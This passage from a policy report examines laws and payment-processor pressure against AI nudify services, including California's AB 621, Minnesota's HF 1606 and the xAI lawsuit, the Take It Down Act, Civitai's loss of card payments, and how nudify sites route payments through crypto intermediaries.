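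A victim can recover up to $50,000 without proving the size of her loss, or $250,000 if the firm acted with malice. A prosecutor can seek $25,000 for each violation, or $50,000 with malice, and does not need to show that anyone was harmed. A disclaimer telling users to get consent is no defence.

Suppose a prosecutor in Los Angeles buys a fake nude from a website and traces the payment to a small card processor. She can send the processor the evidence on 1 March. If it is still taking the site's payments in April, she can sue it without knowing who owns the site, and the processor will have to overcome the presumption against it.

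Hosts and app stores may be able to avoid liability under AB 621 because it does not apply to conduct protected by Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally shields online services from liability for what other people publish on them. A payment firm may find it harder to argue that taking a customer's money counts as publishing. San Francisco appears to have had this in mind when it wrote to Apple and Google about nudify apps in July 2026. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) reports that the city concentrated on the companies' share of in-app payments. The city accused both companies of "knowingly facilitating or recklessly aiding" the sale of the images, which closely follows the wording of AB 621. No court ruling on the 30-day presumption appears to be public yet, so its strength is uncertain.

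### Lawful businesses that lose their accounts

The main objection to these cutoffs is that a private firm can shut down a lawful business without a hearing. Adult performers have complained about this for years. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, told 404 Media that nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses it surveyed had reported being banned by Stripe. Many have to use specialist processors that take a much larger share of their income. Performers found it especially galling that Stripe refused them while serving sites that people used to make sexual images of women without their consent.

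Game developers made a similar complaint in July 2025. After a campaign against games that depict sexual violence, payment firms pressured the online shops Steam and Itch.io. Steam removed some games, and Itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, including many that nobody had accused of anything. Mastercard denied having required restrictions on any game. Steam's owner, Valve, said the pressure had come through processors and banks that cited Mastercard's rules. A developer who wanted to appeal could not easily tell which company had made the decision.

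AI sites have also responded with broad restrictions. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that the model host Tensor.Art temporarily restricted everything related to pornography or real celebrities. That would cover an add-on for making nudes of an actress, but also add-ons for making pornography of imaginary people or putting a politician in a cartoon.

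Firms have a financial reason to remove too much. In 2023 Stripe's standard charge was 2.9 per cent of a payment plus 30 cents, or 59 cents on a $10 subscription. A site with 1,000 subscribers at that price would earn Stripe $590 a month, before Stripe's costs. One $25,000 penalty under AB 621 would equal about three and a half years of that income. Even a few hours of a lawyer's time might cost more than the customer is worth, so the cheapest response to a complaint is to close the account, whether or not the complaint is right.

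### When a request becomes coercion

The US Constitution limits what officials may do to make payment firms, app stores and hosts cut off suppliers, but it does not stop a private firm from dropping a customer on its own initiative. Two cases show where the limit lies.

In June 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard about Backpage, a classified-advertising site whose adult section carried advertisements for prostitution alongside lawful ones. He told them to "cease and desist" from letting people use their cards there, and referred to the federal money-laundering law. Both companies dropped Backpage within days. In *Backpage v. Dart*, a federal appeals court ordered the sheriff to stop making such threats, because he was probably violating the First Amendment's protection of speech, but left him free to criticise Backpage in public. Dart had already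 lost a lawsuit against another site, Craigslist, and the judges thought he was using the card companies to get what he could not win in court.

The Supreme Court took up a similar dispute in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that the alleged conduct would be unconstitutional and let the lawsuit continue. Vullo could prosecute real breaches of insurance law and criticize the NRA, but she could not use her power over insurers to punish the group for its views.

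In cases like these, courts consider the official's wording and authority, any mention of consequences, and whether the firm perceived a threat. By that test, the attorneys general's joint letter looks like lawful persuasion. It acknowledges the companies' First Amendment rights, asks for information and mentions no penalty. California's attorney general described it as an attempt to "open lines of communication" (*Attorney General Bonta to Companies*, 2025).

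South Carolina's attorney general, Alan Wilson, also signed the letter but described it very differently. His office's *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025) told the companies to stop helping people profit from "AI-generated pornography" or "face potential legal consequences". Much AI-generated pornography shows no real person and is legal for adults. If a payment company had dropped a lawful site because of that statement, the site would have had a plausible case under *Backpage*.

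### Notice, appeal and a narrower target

Supporters can answer part of this objection by replacing informal pressure with a statute. A legislature has to debate the law's wording in public, and a firm that thinks the law goes too far can challenge it in court. Dart had no authority over the card networks, so an official who enforces a valid law against a payment company is in a much stronger position than he was. A statute can still violate the First Amendment. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded free-speech objections to AB 621 from a civil liberties group, which also worried about platform liability and the scope of enforcement.

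A narrow definition also helps. AB 621's presumption applies only when the customer's primary purpose is to make sexual deepfakes, so it does not require a processor to drop a games shop, a general image editor or a performer who sells her own videos. But a nudify operator can add ordinary photo filters and claim to run an image editor, much as the pharmacies claimed to sell groceries. A court could look at the operator's advertisements and sales records, but a payment firm with 30 days to decide may not have them.

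AB 621 does not require anyone to tell a wrongly accused customer about the complaint, hear his side or restore his account, and it sets no penalty for a false notice. Other laws do have such protections. Under American copyright law, a host that removes a file after a complaint normally tells the uploader, who can object. The host then restores the file within 14 working days unless the complainant goes to court. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to explain their removals and larger platforms to offer an appeal, although it does not cover payment firms.

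California could add a similar step within its existing 30 days. The processor could forward the notice to the customer, hold his money, and give him ten days to respond. A lawful business could usually respond easily, but a nudify operator would have to produce signed consent from the people in the pictures and probably reveal his identity, so few would be likely to try.

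## The case for punishing abuse and leaving tools lawful

Free-speech and open-source advocates oppose both banning tools and pressuring the firms that serve the tools' makers. They believe the wrong is making or sharing an abusive image of a real person, and that the law should punish whoever does that. Much software, such as a general image editor, has both lawful and abusive uses, and its developer rarely knows which a user intends.

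A rule against the tool also affects people who use it lawfully. It is especially hard on developers who give software away, because they have no staff to monitor users and no income to pay a fine. A law against the abuse itself restricts neither group, and it applies equally to an abuser who uses AI and one who uses Photoshop.

Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, HF 1606, is a good test of this view because both sides have had to argue it in detail in a lawsuit.

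### What HF 1606 prohibits

The Minnesota law, *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service. They must not let users access, download or use it to "nudify" an image, and they must not nudify an image for a user. Nobody may advertise such a service. To nudify an image is to alter or generate it so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the person depicted.

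Under Minnesota's nudification ban, the state's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages. The law took effect on 1 August 2026. Legislators had voted 197 to 1 for it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

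HF 1606 exempts tools that require "technical skill", defined as substantial skill and judgement by the user in controlling the output. This protects traditional photo-editing software, but its effect on image generators run on a user's own computer is unclear. Installing an open-weight model takes some skill, but the definition counts only skill in controlling the output, and once the model is installed the user may only have to type a sentence.

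The law has no exception for consent. It also imposes *strict liability*, which means the owner can be liable without knowing about the image or intending anyone to make it. On MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026), the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff pointed out that even a provider that tried to stop the use could be liable. The British offence, by contrast, has a defence for people who took all reasonable steps.

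Suppose two people run a general photo editor that blocks requests for nudity, and ten users in Minnesota each get past the filter once. Their company could owe up to $5 million. A court might set a much smaller penalty, but they cannot count on that, and no amount of care would remove the risk entirely. Their safest choice would be to withdraw the editor from Minnesota.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the company behind Grok, sued on 27 July. As Levy and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning ‘nudification’ technology*, it accepted that the state has an interest in banning the distribution of fake nudes made without consent. It argued that HF 1606 goes much further and violates the First Amendment. The law covers pictures that the person shown agreed to, or even made herself, and offers no "safe harbor" to companies that try in good faith to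 prevent abuse. The libertarian magazine Reason raised similar concerns in *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026). According to TechSpot, xAI calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images could face penalties of $50 billion.

The company also objects to how HF 1606 defines "intimate part". The bill borrows the definition from Minnesota's sexual assault law, where the term includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. That list makes sense for unwanted touching, but in a law about pictures it may cover shirtless men and people in swimwear. One of xAI's examples, according to Gizmodo, is an AI image of the governor of Illinois and a former governor of New Jersey as sumo wrestlers.

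The US Justice Department filed a statement in the case on 18 August. It took no position on whether the court should block HF 1606, but argued that the law goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Unlike xAI, the ACLU of Minnesota, a civil-liberties group, supported the bill (*HF 1606*, 2026).

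Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law before it took effect. In his *Order* of 31 July (Frank, 2026), he wrote that xAI's wait of nearly three months after the governor signed the bill suggested the harm was not immediate. xAI then sought a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement while the lawsuit continued. A court deciding such a request considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, how that harm compares with the harm to the state, and the public interest.

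On 4 September Frank refused the injunction because xAI had not shown irreparable harm and the public interest favoured the state. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes. He called the constitutional issues "complex", according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

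On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Judges usually consider a company's chances of winning before granting such a request, so the order is a mildly good sign for xAI, but nobody outside the court knows which argument persuaded them. The appeal was still under review in early November, when Kosseff (2026) wrote in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that it may settle what an AI company must know or intend before a state can hold it liable. No later ruling appears to have been made public by early December.

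### Strict scrutiny and Minnesota's earlier law

American courts apply *strict scrutiny* to most laws that restrict speech because of its content. Few laws meet this standard, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored, using the least restrictive means of serving that interest.

Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt dislikes nudify apps and thinks people should shun those who use them, but he expects HF 1606 to fail. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026), he argues that Minnesota ignored a lesson from its own courts. A decade ago the state made it a crime to share private sexual images of people without their consent. It defended that law by asking the Minnesota Supreme Court to treat such images as a new category of speech that the First Amendment does not protect. The court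 refused in 2020 but upheld the law under strict scrutiny, because the law covered a narrow class of harmful images and clearly exempted cases unlikely to cause harm.

| | Earlier law on sharing intimate images | HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The person who shares the image | Whoever owns, controls or advertises the tool |
| Consent of the person shown | No offence | Makes no difference |
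| Knowledge | The sharer knew, or should have known, that the person did not consent | Not required |
| Exceptions | Several, including for reporting crimes and for medical treatment | Tools that require technical skill |

The missing consent exception is the hardest of these differences to defend. If the state's interest is protecting people from fake nudes made without their consent, banning consensual ones does little to serve it. Minnesota could have included a consent exception and still covered almost every commercial nudify site, since those sites make no serious attempt to check whether the person depicted agreed.

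A knowledge requirement would be harder to write. According to Levy and Ortutay, Texas makes the owner of a site or app liable if he knew the person shown had not consented, or if he fails to remove the image promptly after someone tells him. That protects the careful owner of a photo editor, but an operator who never asks about consent can claim he did not know. A test based on the tool's main purpose, like the one in California's AB 621, avoids this problem because a court can look at how the operator advertises the tool. Masnick's criticism of HF 1606 is convincing, but it does not show that every ban on nudify tools would fail.

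### Minnesota's reply

In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that strict scrutiny does not apply because HF 1606 regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone says. It says xAI's users may be expressing themselves when they make a picture, but xAI is only providing a product. The office relies on a case about software that breaks the copy protection on films and books. The judges in that case compared selling such software to selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops, which is different from reading the books.

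If the courts agree, they will apply *intermediate scrutiny*. The state would then need to show only that the law serves a substantial interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary.

The comparison with lock picks works well for a site that only undresses people, but less well for a general image generator. Asking Grok to put a hat on a senator creates no liability under HF 1606, but asking for a bare chest may, and the only difference is what the picture shows. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) makes a similar argument about a lawsuit over a chatbot's messages. It argues that if the alleged harm comes entirely from the words, the claim is still about content, even if the words are called a design fault. xAI probably has the better argument here, at least for general tools.

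The state also defends the law's breadth, arguing that parody is exempt because the law covers only images realistic enough for people to believe the body part is real. That would protect a cartoon, but people may need the context to recognise a photorealistic image of a politician with somebody else's torso as a joke. On consent, the state replies that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one with a camera. That is usually true, though an artist may want an image of herself that no camera could take.

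The state's answer about swimwear may weaken its case. The state argues that a swimmer who chooses to appear in a Speedo differs from a fully clothed person whom software puts into one, and that the law covers only the second picture. Many people would agree that such a picture can be degrading. But the state has now confirmed that a "nudification" law applies to pictures without nudity, which makes it harder to call the law narrow.

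A procedural argument may help the state more. xAI challenged the whole law before anyone had enforced it, so it has to show that the unconstitutional applications of HF 1606 are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. The First Amendment does not protect child sexual abuse material or obscenity, and Minnesota can clearly ban tools from producing those. xAI gave examples of lawful pictures the law might cover but did not estimate how many there are. It did disclose that it had made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026. A court could therefore leave HF 1606 in force and let companies challenge its worst applications one at a time.

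Minnesota's law had already changed Grok in the state before the appeals court paused it in September, according to *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026), and xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for users there. The state can cite this as evidence that a company can switch off the harmful function and keep the rest. Critics can answer that fear of penalties makes companies remove lawful functions too, although xAI had a reason to stress that problem while it was suing. A hobbyist who gives away a program, however, cannot remove anything from copies people already have.

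### The Take It Down Act

xAI argued that Minnesota could rely on less restrictive laws that already exist. One of them is the federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Act leaves tools lawful and deals with the publication of images in two ways.

Its criminal part makes it an offence to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. The image may be real or a "digital forgery", a fake that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a genuine picture. If the person shown is an adult, the publisher must have intended to cause harm or caused it. The offence does not apply if the image is a matter of public concern, or if the person had voluntarily exposed in public what it shows. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

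These conditions make the Act much closer to Minnesota's earlier law than to HF 1606. They also leave a gap, because someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his own computer has not published it. Supporters of punishing conduct could close the gap without banning any software by also making creation a crime, as Britain has done. Such a law might face stronger constitutional objections in the United States. xAI argues that the state's interest is different when nobody has shared the image, while Minnesota replies that the injury occurs as soon as the software makes the image.

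The Act's other part has applied since 19 May 2026. A covered platform must give people a way to report intimate images published without their consent, and must remove an image and any identical copies it knows of within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty and can seek up to $53,088 for each violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply*.

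Even this narrower approach can lead platforms to remove lawful speech. The Act protects a platform that takes down a lawful image in good faith, but it does not give the person who posted the image a way to object. Because platforms have only two days to investigate, they will often delete images to be safe, much as payment firms drop lawful customers. A mistaken removal normally does less harm, though, because the user loses one picture rather than a livelihood.

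### Removal requests to a nudify site

Soon after the removal duty took effect, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 nudify websites, which it did not name publicly. JURIST reports that the agency accused the sites of having no process for requesting removal, told them to comply immediately and threatened legal action. The week before, the agency had reminded 15 large companies, including Apple, Meta and X, of their obligations.

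The FTC can easily prove that a site has no request form, because an investigator only has to visit the site. The agency doesn't need to find a victim or prove what any customer did with a picture. But a nudify site could respond to the letter by adding a form and keep making fake nudes.

The form would help few victims. Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a colleague to a nudify site, downloads the result and sends it to three friends. The colleague may learn about the picture from one of them, but a fake nude does not normally show which site made it. Her request must also identify the image and help the site locate it, and she has no web address to give because the site showed the picture only to the man. Even if she finds the right site and it deletes its copy, the man and his friends still have theirs.

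It is also uncertain whether the Act applies to these services. It covers services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, and services that regularly publish intimate images without consent or make them available. A site with a public gallery of customers' pictures is fairly clearly covered. An operator who returns each picture privately could argue that he runs a tool, not a forum. The FTC could reply that giving the picture to a customer makes it available, and its letters suggest it is willing to test a broad reading.

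The removal duty works much better against the platforms where people share the images. When a victim finds a fake nude on a social network, she can send the network the image's address, and the network is legally required to act even if nobody knows who made it.

### Unknown abusers and late discovery

A law that punishes abusers can be enforced only when they can be identified. More than half of victims do not know who targeted them, according to legislative testimony cited by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. The office does not explain how that figure was reached or whether it covers only fake images, so it is a rough guide. Even if the true share were much lower, many victims would be unable to tell the police who abused them.

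Police can sometimes find the name themselves by asking a platform or payment firm for its records. xAI's figures suggest that this has seldom led to an arrest so far. Besides its 70,000 reports in 2026, the company disclosed 50,000 suspended accounts and 244 arrests, or about one arrest for every 290 reports. This ratio exaggerates the failure, because several reports may concern one person and arrests can come many months later. But police treat child sexual abuse material more seriously than any other category, and it is hard to see why they would do better with fake nudes of adults.

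Even when victims know who the abuser is, the law may not apply to him. Three women told Minnesota legislators that a man they had known and trusted had made fake sexual images of them and dozens of others. One had been his friend for more than 20 years, and he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account. Another missed two months of work and went into debt while she tried to recover and to help find and notify the other women. The Take It Down Act would punish such a man if he published the images and caused harm, but not if he only made them, however many women he targeted.

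The other difficulty is timing, because the 48 hours begin when the platform receives a request, and a victim cannot send one until she finds the image. RAINN, an American organisation that campaigns against sexual violence, gave the legislature an account from a woman whose fake images spread across several pornographic sites under her real name. She did not find out for more than seven months, and by then each image had hundreds of thousands of views. "Once those images are out there, there's really no bringing them back", Jess Hanson, the chief author of HF 1606 in the Minnesota House, told CBS News.

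Advocates can fairly reply that most criminal law acts after harm is done but still prevents some harm by deterrence. A man with a job and a family may well decide not to make a fake nude of a colleague if he expects to be prosecuted. Deterrence is weaker when he believes nobody will find out, and the privacy of a nudify site encourages that belief. Deterrence also depends on users knowing the law, which many teenagers probably don't.

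These facts support acting on the supply of tools, but they do not justify every feature of HF 1606. A law limited to services whose main purpose is to undress people in images without their consent could prevent some of those images, and it would leave general editors and most free software alone. Enforcing it would still require finding whoever runs the service.

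## Does cutting off payment shrink the supply?

Payment firms can drop a nudify service quickly, but it is harder to show that this reduces the number of abusive tools or pictures. The best-documented cut-off of an AI site happened in 2025 to Civitai, a model host rather than a nudify service. Civitai also runs an image generator, and users pay for pictures with an on-site currency called Buzz. Most of its business was lawful, so it had more to gain than a nudify site from satisfying payment firms.

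### Civitai, January to May 2025

Civitai (2025) later told its users that in January 2025 payment processors had given it an ultimatum to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai made a smaller concession in April, when it banned several more categories of content to meet the processors' needs (Civitai, *From Regex to Real-Time*, 2025). According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the new rules prohibited depictions of incest, self-harm, certain fetishes, hypnosis and guns pointed at people. Civitai also stopped users from earning money on content that showed real people and made that content harder to find, but did not yet ban it.

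The concessions did not stop the card processor from leaving. On 20 May, Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the processor would stop serving the site that Friday, but the processor left a day early without warning. LA Weekly attributes the decision to the processor's discomfort with AI-generated explicit content. Civitai blamed the industry's policies, "not anything users did", although reporters had been documenting the site's role in nonconsensual pornography since 2023.

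On 22 May Civitai went further and banned all models and images of real people, including fan art of a film character if it looked like the actor. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said the change had to be complete within the week. The announcement also cited the Take It Down Act, signed days earlier, and the EU's AI Act. But payment better explains the hurry, because the American law gave platforms another year before its removal requirement took effect.

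The ban removed models that abusers used. Civitai had always prohibited sexual images of real people, but it let users upload add-on models for real faces and others for graphic sex acts. Maiberg (2025) explained in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow to the Nonconsensual* that people downloaded both kinds, combined them at home or on rented computers, and posted the results elsewhere. After the ban, one prolific maker of such images complained on Telegram that losing the face models "really affect me". A member of a group trying to archive the models said that many thousands could not be backed up, though 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users did re-upload others.

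Maiberg expected the ban to hamper these makers only temporarily. He also doubted that Civitai could enforce it fully, since software that recognises celebrities can't identify add-ons depicting private individuals, such as a neighbour.

In January, the processors had demanded an end to all sexual content. Civitai kept the pornography but stopped hosting depictions of real people. This did more for victims of fake nudes than the processors had required, but it also penalized users who had made harmless portraits.

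### Half as many buyers

Civitai had told users to expect card payments to return in June. Instead it spent the summer trying gift cards, cryptocurrency and other substitutes. The number of people buying Buzz fell 53 per cent, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. This appears to be the only public before-and-after figure for an AI image site that lost its card processor.

Losing card payments probably caused much of the fall, but perhaps not all of it. Before the cut-off, Civitai urged customers to buy bulk packs and annual memberships, which include Buzz every month. Customers who stocked up in May had less reason to buy in September. Others may have left because of the new content rules. The figure also counts buyers rather than revenue, so it would overstate the financial loss if the remaining buyers each spent more.

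Use of the site seems to have fallen much less. *Beyond the Peak* (2025), a Civitai user's unofficial count, puts the number of images published there at 6.15 million in March and 5.50 million in June, a drop of 11 per cent. The decline began in April, when the new rules arrived and customers could still pay by card. The count excludes private images, which probably include most of the abusive ones, and it ends in early July, so it can't be compared directly with the September sales figure. But it suggests that many people kept making images after they stopped paying.

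They could do so partly because Civitai gave away some of its currency, Buzz, to reward users for taking part in the site. In October 2025, Civitai began taking cards again for a separate version without sexual content. To meet processors' requirements, it stopped letting anyone spend the free Buzz on explicit images. Users who had made these images for free now had to buy Buzz or earn another kind of Buzz from other users. This restriction may have reduced explicit output more than the loss of cards did, but Civitai has published no figures.

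### Tensor.Art, and both sites since

After Civitai's ban, many users moved their models to a rival host, Tensor.Art, which had a feature for importing them. In July 2025, about seven weeks after the ban, Tensor.Art was also under payment pressure. It announced its own restrictions on pornography and celebrities and switched off the import feature. According to 404 Media, Tensor.Art cited requirements from card organisations and national regulators, and said the controversy over real people on Civitai had spread to it through the imports.

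Tensor.Art called the restrictions temporary and said it was looking for compliant ways to restore the content it had hidden. No public record appears to show whether it restored the content.

Civitai resumed card payments in October 2025 through a version of its site called Civitai Green, with Stripe as the processor. It credited the deal to its moderation system, which let it show payment companies how quickly it could enforce a new rule. A month later it still listed celebrity detection among its checks. In April 2026 it made civitai.com the version without sexual content and moved the rest to civitai.red, largely because of pressure from payment processors, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Sogni's *Civitai alternative*, a competitor's marketing page, says the adult site accepts only cryptocurrency.

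Both Civitai sites were active in late November 2026. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) lists new image and video models almost every week, and a new service that lets users pay each other to make custom add-ons. Eighteen months after the cut-off, payment firms had pushed Civitai's explicit material onto a separate site and helped remove its models of real people, but they had not closed the business or ended its trade in pornography.

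### About 16 cents a visitor

A nudify service sells abusive pictures, so it has no harmless version to offer instead. If it loses card payments, it must find another way to charge or operate on less revenue.

Lakatos estimated that the 85 nudify sites he studied made up to $36 million a year combined, which Indicator believed was the first estimate of the industry's turnover. He based it on a manual review of what the sites sell and on data from third-party platforms, not on the businesses' accounts. The sites had about 18.5 million visitors a month, or 222 million a year if a person is counted again each month. That works out to at most about 16 cents per visitor per month, since $36 million is the top of the estimate. Income per visit would be lower still because some people visit several times a month.

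Most visitors evidently pay nothing. ISD found that sites typically give away one to five images and then sell credits or subscriptions. The cheapest bundles and monthly plans cost about $10. If every buyer spent $10 a month, 16 cents per visitor would mean that about one visitor in 60 bought anything.

Low income per visitor need not mean low profit, because images cost so little to make. Suppose each visitor takes five free images, and each image needs ten seconds on a rented H100 at $1.80 an hour. The five images then cost 2.5 cents. Suppose also that the site pays 40 per cent of its income to affiliates who send it customers. ISD found one site offering up to that share. The table shows the result for 100 visitors, before staff costs, payment fees and the small cost of the paid images.

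| Per 100 visitors | Cards accepted | Half the buyers give up |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $16.00 | $8.00 |
| Commission to affiliates | $6.40 | $3.20 |
| Computing for free images | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Left over | $7.10 | $2.30 |
| Left over if the site also spends $5 on advertising | $2.10 | −$2.70 |

In this example, losing half the buyers cuts the surplus by two-thirds, but the site stays open unless it has to pay for advertising to attract visitors. Sales would have to fall by about three-quarters before a site that doesn't advertise lost money on each visitor. These costs are assumptions, and real costs may differ a good deal. Still, payment friction appears to threaten newcomers more than established sites, which get over half their visits from people who already know the address. If the customers of failed sites move to the survivors, a cut-off could therefore reduce the number of sites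 without greatly reducing the number of pictures.

Making payment less convenient also discourages small purchases the most. Civitai's release notes mention a minimum for cryptocurrency deposits, and a customer who sends less cannot get the money back. Someone who wants one $1 picture may decide that buying cryptocurrency isn't worth the trouble, while a regular customer only has to learn how to do it once. Casual users, including teenagers, who come for the free images and low prices are probably the most likely to give up.

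### How nudify sites collect money

ISD's March 2026 survey of 181 nudify sites found signs of Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20. Visa's branding appeared on 19 and Mastercard's on 14. ISD describes conventional card processing as the most common payment method in the sample. At first glance, these findings suggest that payment firms have hardly begun to act.

The counts are weak evidence that these sites take payments through the companies. ISD's software looked for the companies' names, logos or code, and ISD did not verify that any of the sites could take a payment through them. A nudify site may display a card logo to look trustworthy. A text search for "Square" could also pick up the word where it describes the shape of a picture. Even if the counts for Square, Stripe and PayPal did not overlap, they would together cover fewer than half of the 181 sites. ISD found no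 evidence that the payment companies know of any use of their services by these sites.

ISD then examined 28 of the busier sites by hand and followed the payments to the processor. The card options it traced ran through cryptocurrency intermediaries. On some sites, the customer sees a familiar card checkout, but the site receives cryptocurrency. The customer's bank may therefore treat the transaction as a purchase from a cryptocurrency firm and never learn what the customer was buying.

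At least four of the 28 accepted Telegram Stars, an in-app currency that people buy through Apple's or Google's app store. Many nudify bots inside Telegram accept no other payment. Apple and Google prohibit apps that make nonconsensual nudes, but they process only the purchase of Stars, and the customer chooses the bot afterwards.

One site with more than a million visitors a month accepted 12 cryptocurrencies and used paid go-betweens, whom it called "dealers". A customer sent money to a dealer's personal account on Venmo, Cash App, Zelle, Revolut or a similar service, and the dealer passed it on, presumably after taking a cut. The operators recruited dealers through a public Google form that advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

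| Route | What the bank or card company is likely to see | Who could still refuse the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Card through a cryptocurrency intermediary | A purchase from a cryptocurrency firm | The intermediary |
| Telegram Stars | An app-store purchase | Telegram, or Apple and Google through their terms for Telegram |
| Paid go-between | A transfer between two people | The payment app, one account at a time |
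| Cryptocurrency sent directly | Nothing at the time of the sale | Possibly the exchange that sold the customer the coins |

These arrangements are fairly good evidence that ordinary card accounts have become hard for nudify sites to get or keep. A business that could easily open one would have little reason to recruit strangers and share its income with them. The arrangements are also evidence that a site can stay open after losing such an account, since the site that uses dealers is one of the busier ones in the sample.

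Most of the payment routes still pass through a company that officials can identify. Lakatos found in 2025 that some sites took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal or Telegram, in some cases using one shared intermediary. If a few such firms serve most of the market, they could matter as much as the three banks that handled nearly all the spam trade. No published count shows whether they do. ISD did not report how many intermediaries were behind the card pages of its 28 sites or how much money each handled.

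Direct cryptocurrency payments are harder to interrupt, but it is unclear how much nudify sites depend on them. ISD's software found references to cryptocurrency on only 24 of the 181 sites. This is probably an undercount, because several processors create a new address for each sale, which an automated scan does not catch. The count also does not measure what share of customers pay this way.

Cutting off customers' payments does not necessarily stop a site from paying its affiliates, the people who promote it. At least 12 of the 181 sites had pages for affiliate programmes. One site claimed to have paid affiliates more than $2.6 million, with weekly payments in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. It was advertising to new affiliates, so the figure may be exaggerated. But if it is roughly true, a commission of no more than 40 per cent implies at least $6.5 million in sales from referred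 customers alone.

### What payment pressure changes, and for whom

People often cite the Civitai and ISD evidence in the same argument, but it concerns different kinds of business. Civitai changed its rules because it had lawful customers and investors and wanted Stripe back. It kept the April restrictions even after they failed to satisfy its processor, explaining that dropping them would end its talks with other processors. A platform like that will give up its most abusive content to protect the rest, and payment firms can influence it as long as it hopes to regain their services.

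A dedicated nudify service has nothing comparable to offer. No mainstream processor would knowingly take it back, so once it has moved to intermediaries or Stars, the card companies have little left to threaten it with. They can still keep its costs high and its checkout awkward, which helps but does not end the abuse. Part of the added cost also goes to intermediaries and dealers, which gives them their own reasons to keep the market going.

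Payment pressure can affect people who generate images at home, but indirectly and with a delay. They pay nobody to use files already on their machines, and the pressure can't remove copies they downloaded before a ban. But they still want new faces and new base models, as the Telegram user's complaint about Civitai's ban shows, and they were getting many of them from a host that needed a card processor. They lose access to new files there when the host stops offering them.

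### The missing sales figures

None of this evidence shows whether a nudify site sells fewer pictures after it loses a way of taking payment. Measuring that would require sales data from the site and its competitors for some months before and after the cut-off, because customers may move to a rival. Civitai's figure comes closest, but it covers a general platform that changed its content rules in the same months, and it does not show how many of the lost buyers had been making sexual images of real people. The number of nudify sites is a poor substitute for sales data, because an operator can add a site after a cut-off without gaining a customer.

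Payment companies and Telegram have some of the missing records but have not published them. A prosecutor who sues an operator or an intermediary could ask for them. Researchers could also study cryptocurrency payments without anyone's cooperation, because many cryptocurrencies record every payment in public and 20 of ISD's 181 sites displayed fixed addresses. If one of those sites lost its card option, a steep rise in payments to its address would suggest that card customers were switching to cryptocurrency. No rise would suggest that they had given up or gone to another site.

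Repeated test purchases, like those in the spam studies, would show how long each site stayed unable to charge customers. A card network could also act on complaints against a random half of the nudify sites it identifies, wait three months before acting on the others, and compare the two groups' traffic. The delay would do harm, because the sites in the second group would keep making pictures of people without their consent. But networks already act on complaints at different times, so they may be able to make much of the comparison from existing records.

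## Do removals by app stores and hosts last?

Anyone can search an app store again a month after a removal, whereas outsiders can seldom tell whether a payment firm has dropped a nudify service. Researchers repeated such searches several times in 2026. Apple and Google took down many of the nudify apps reported to them, but investigators who tried less obvious search terms kept finding others.

### Four audits of the app stores

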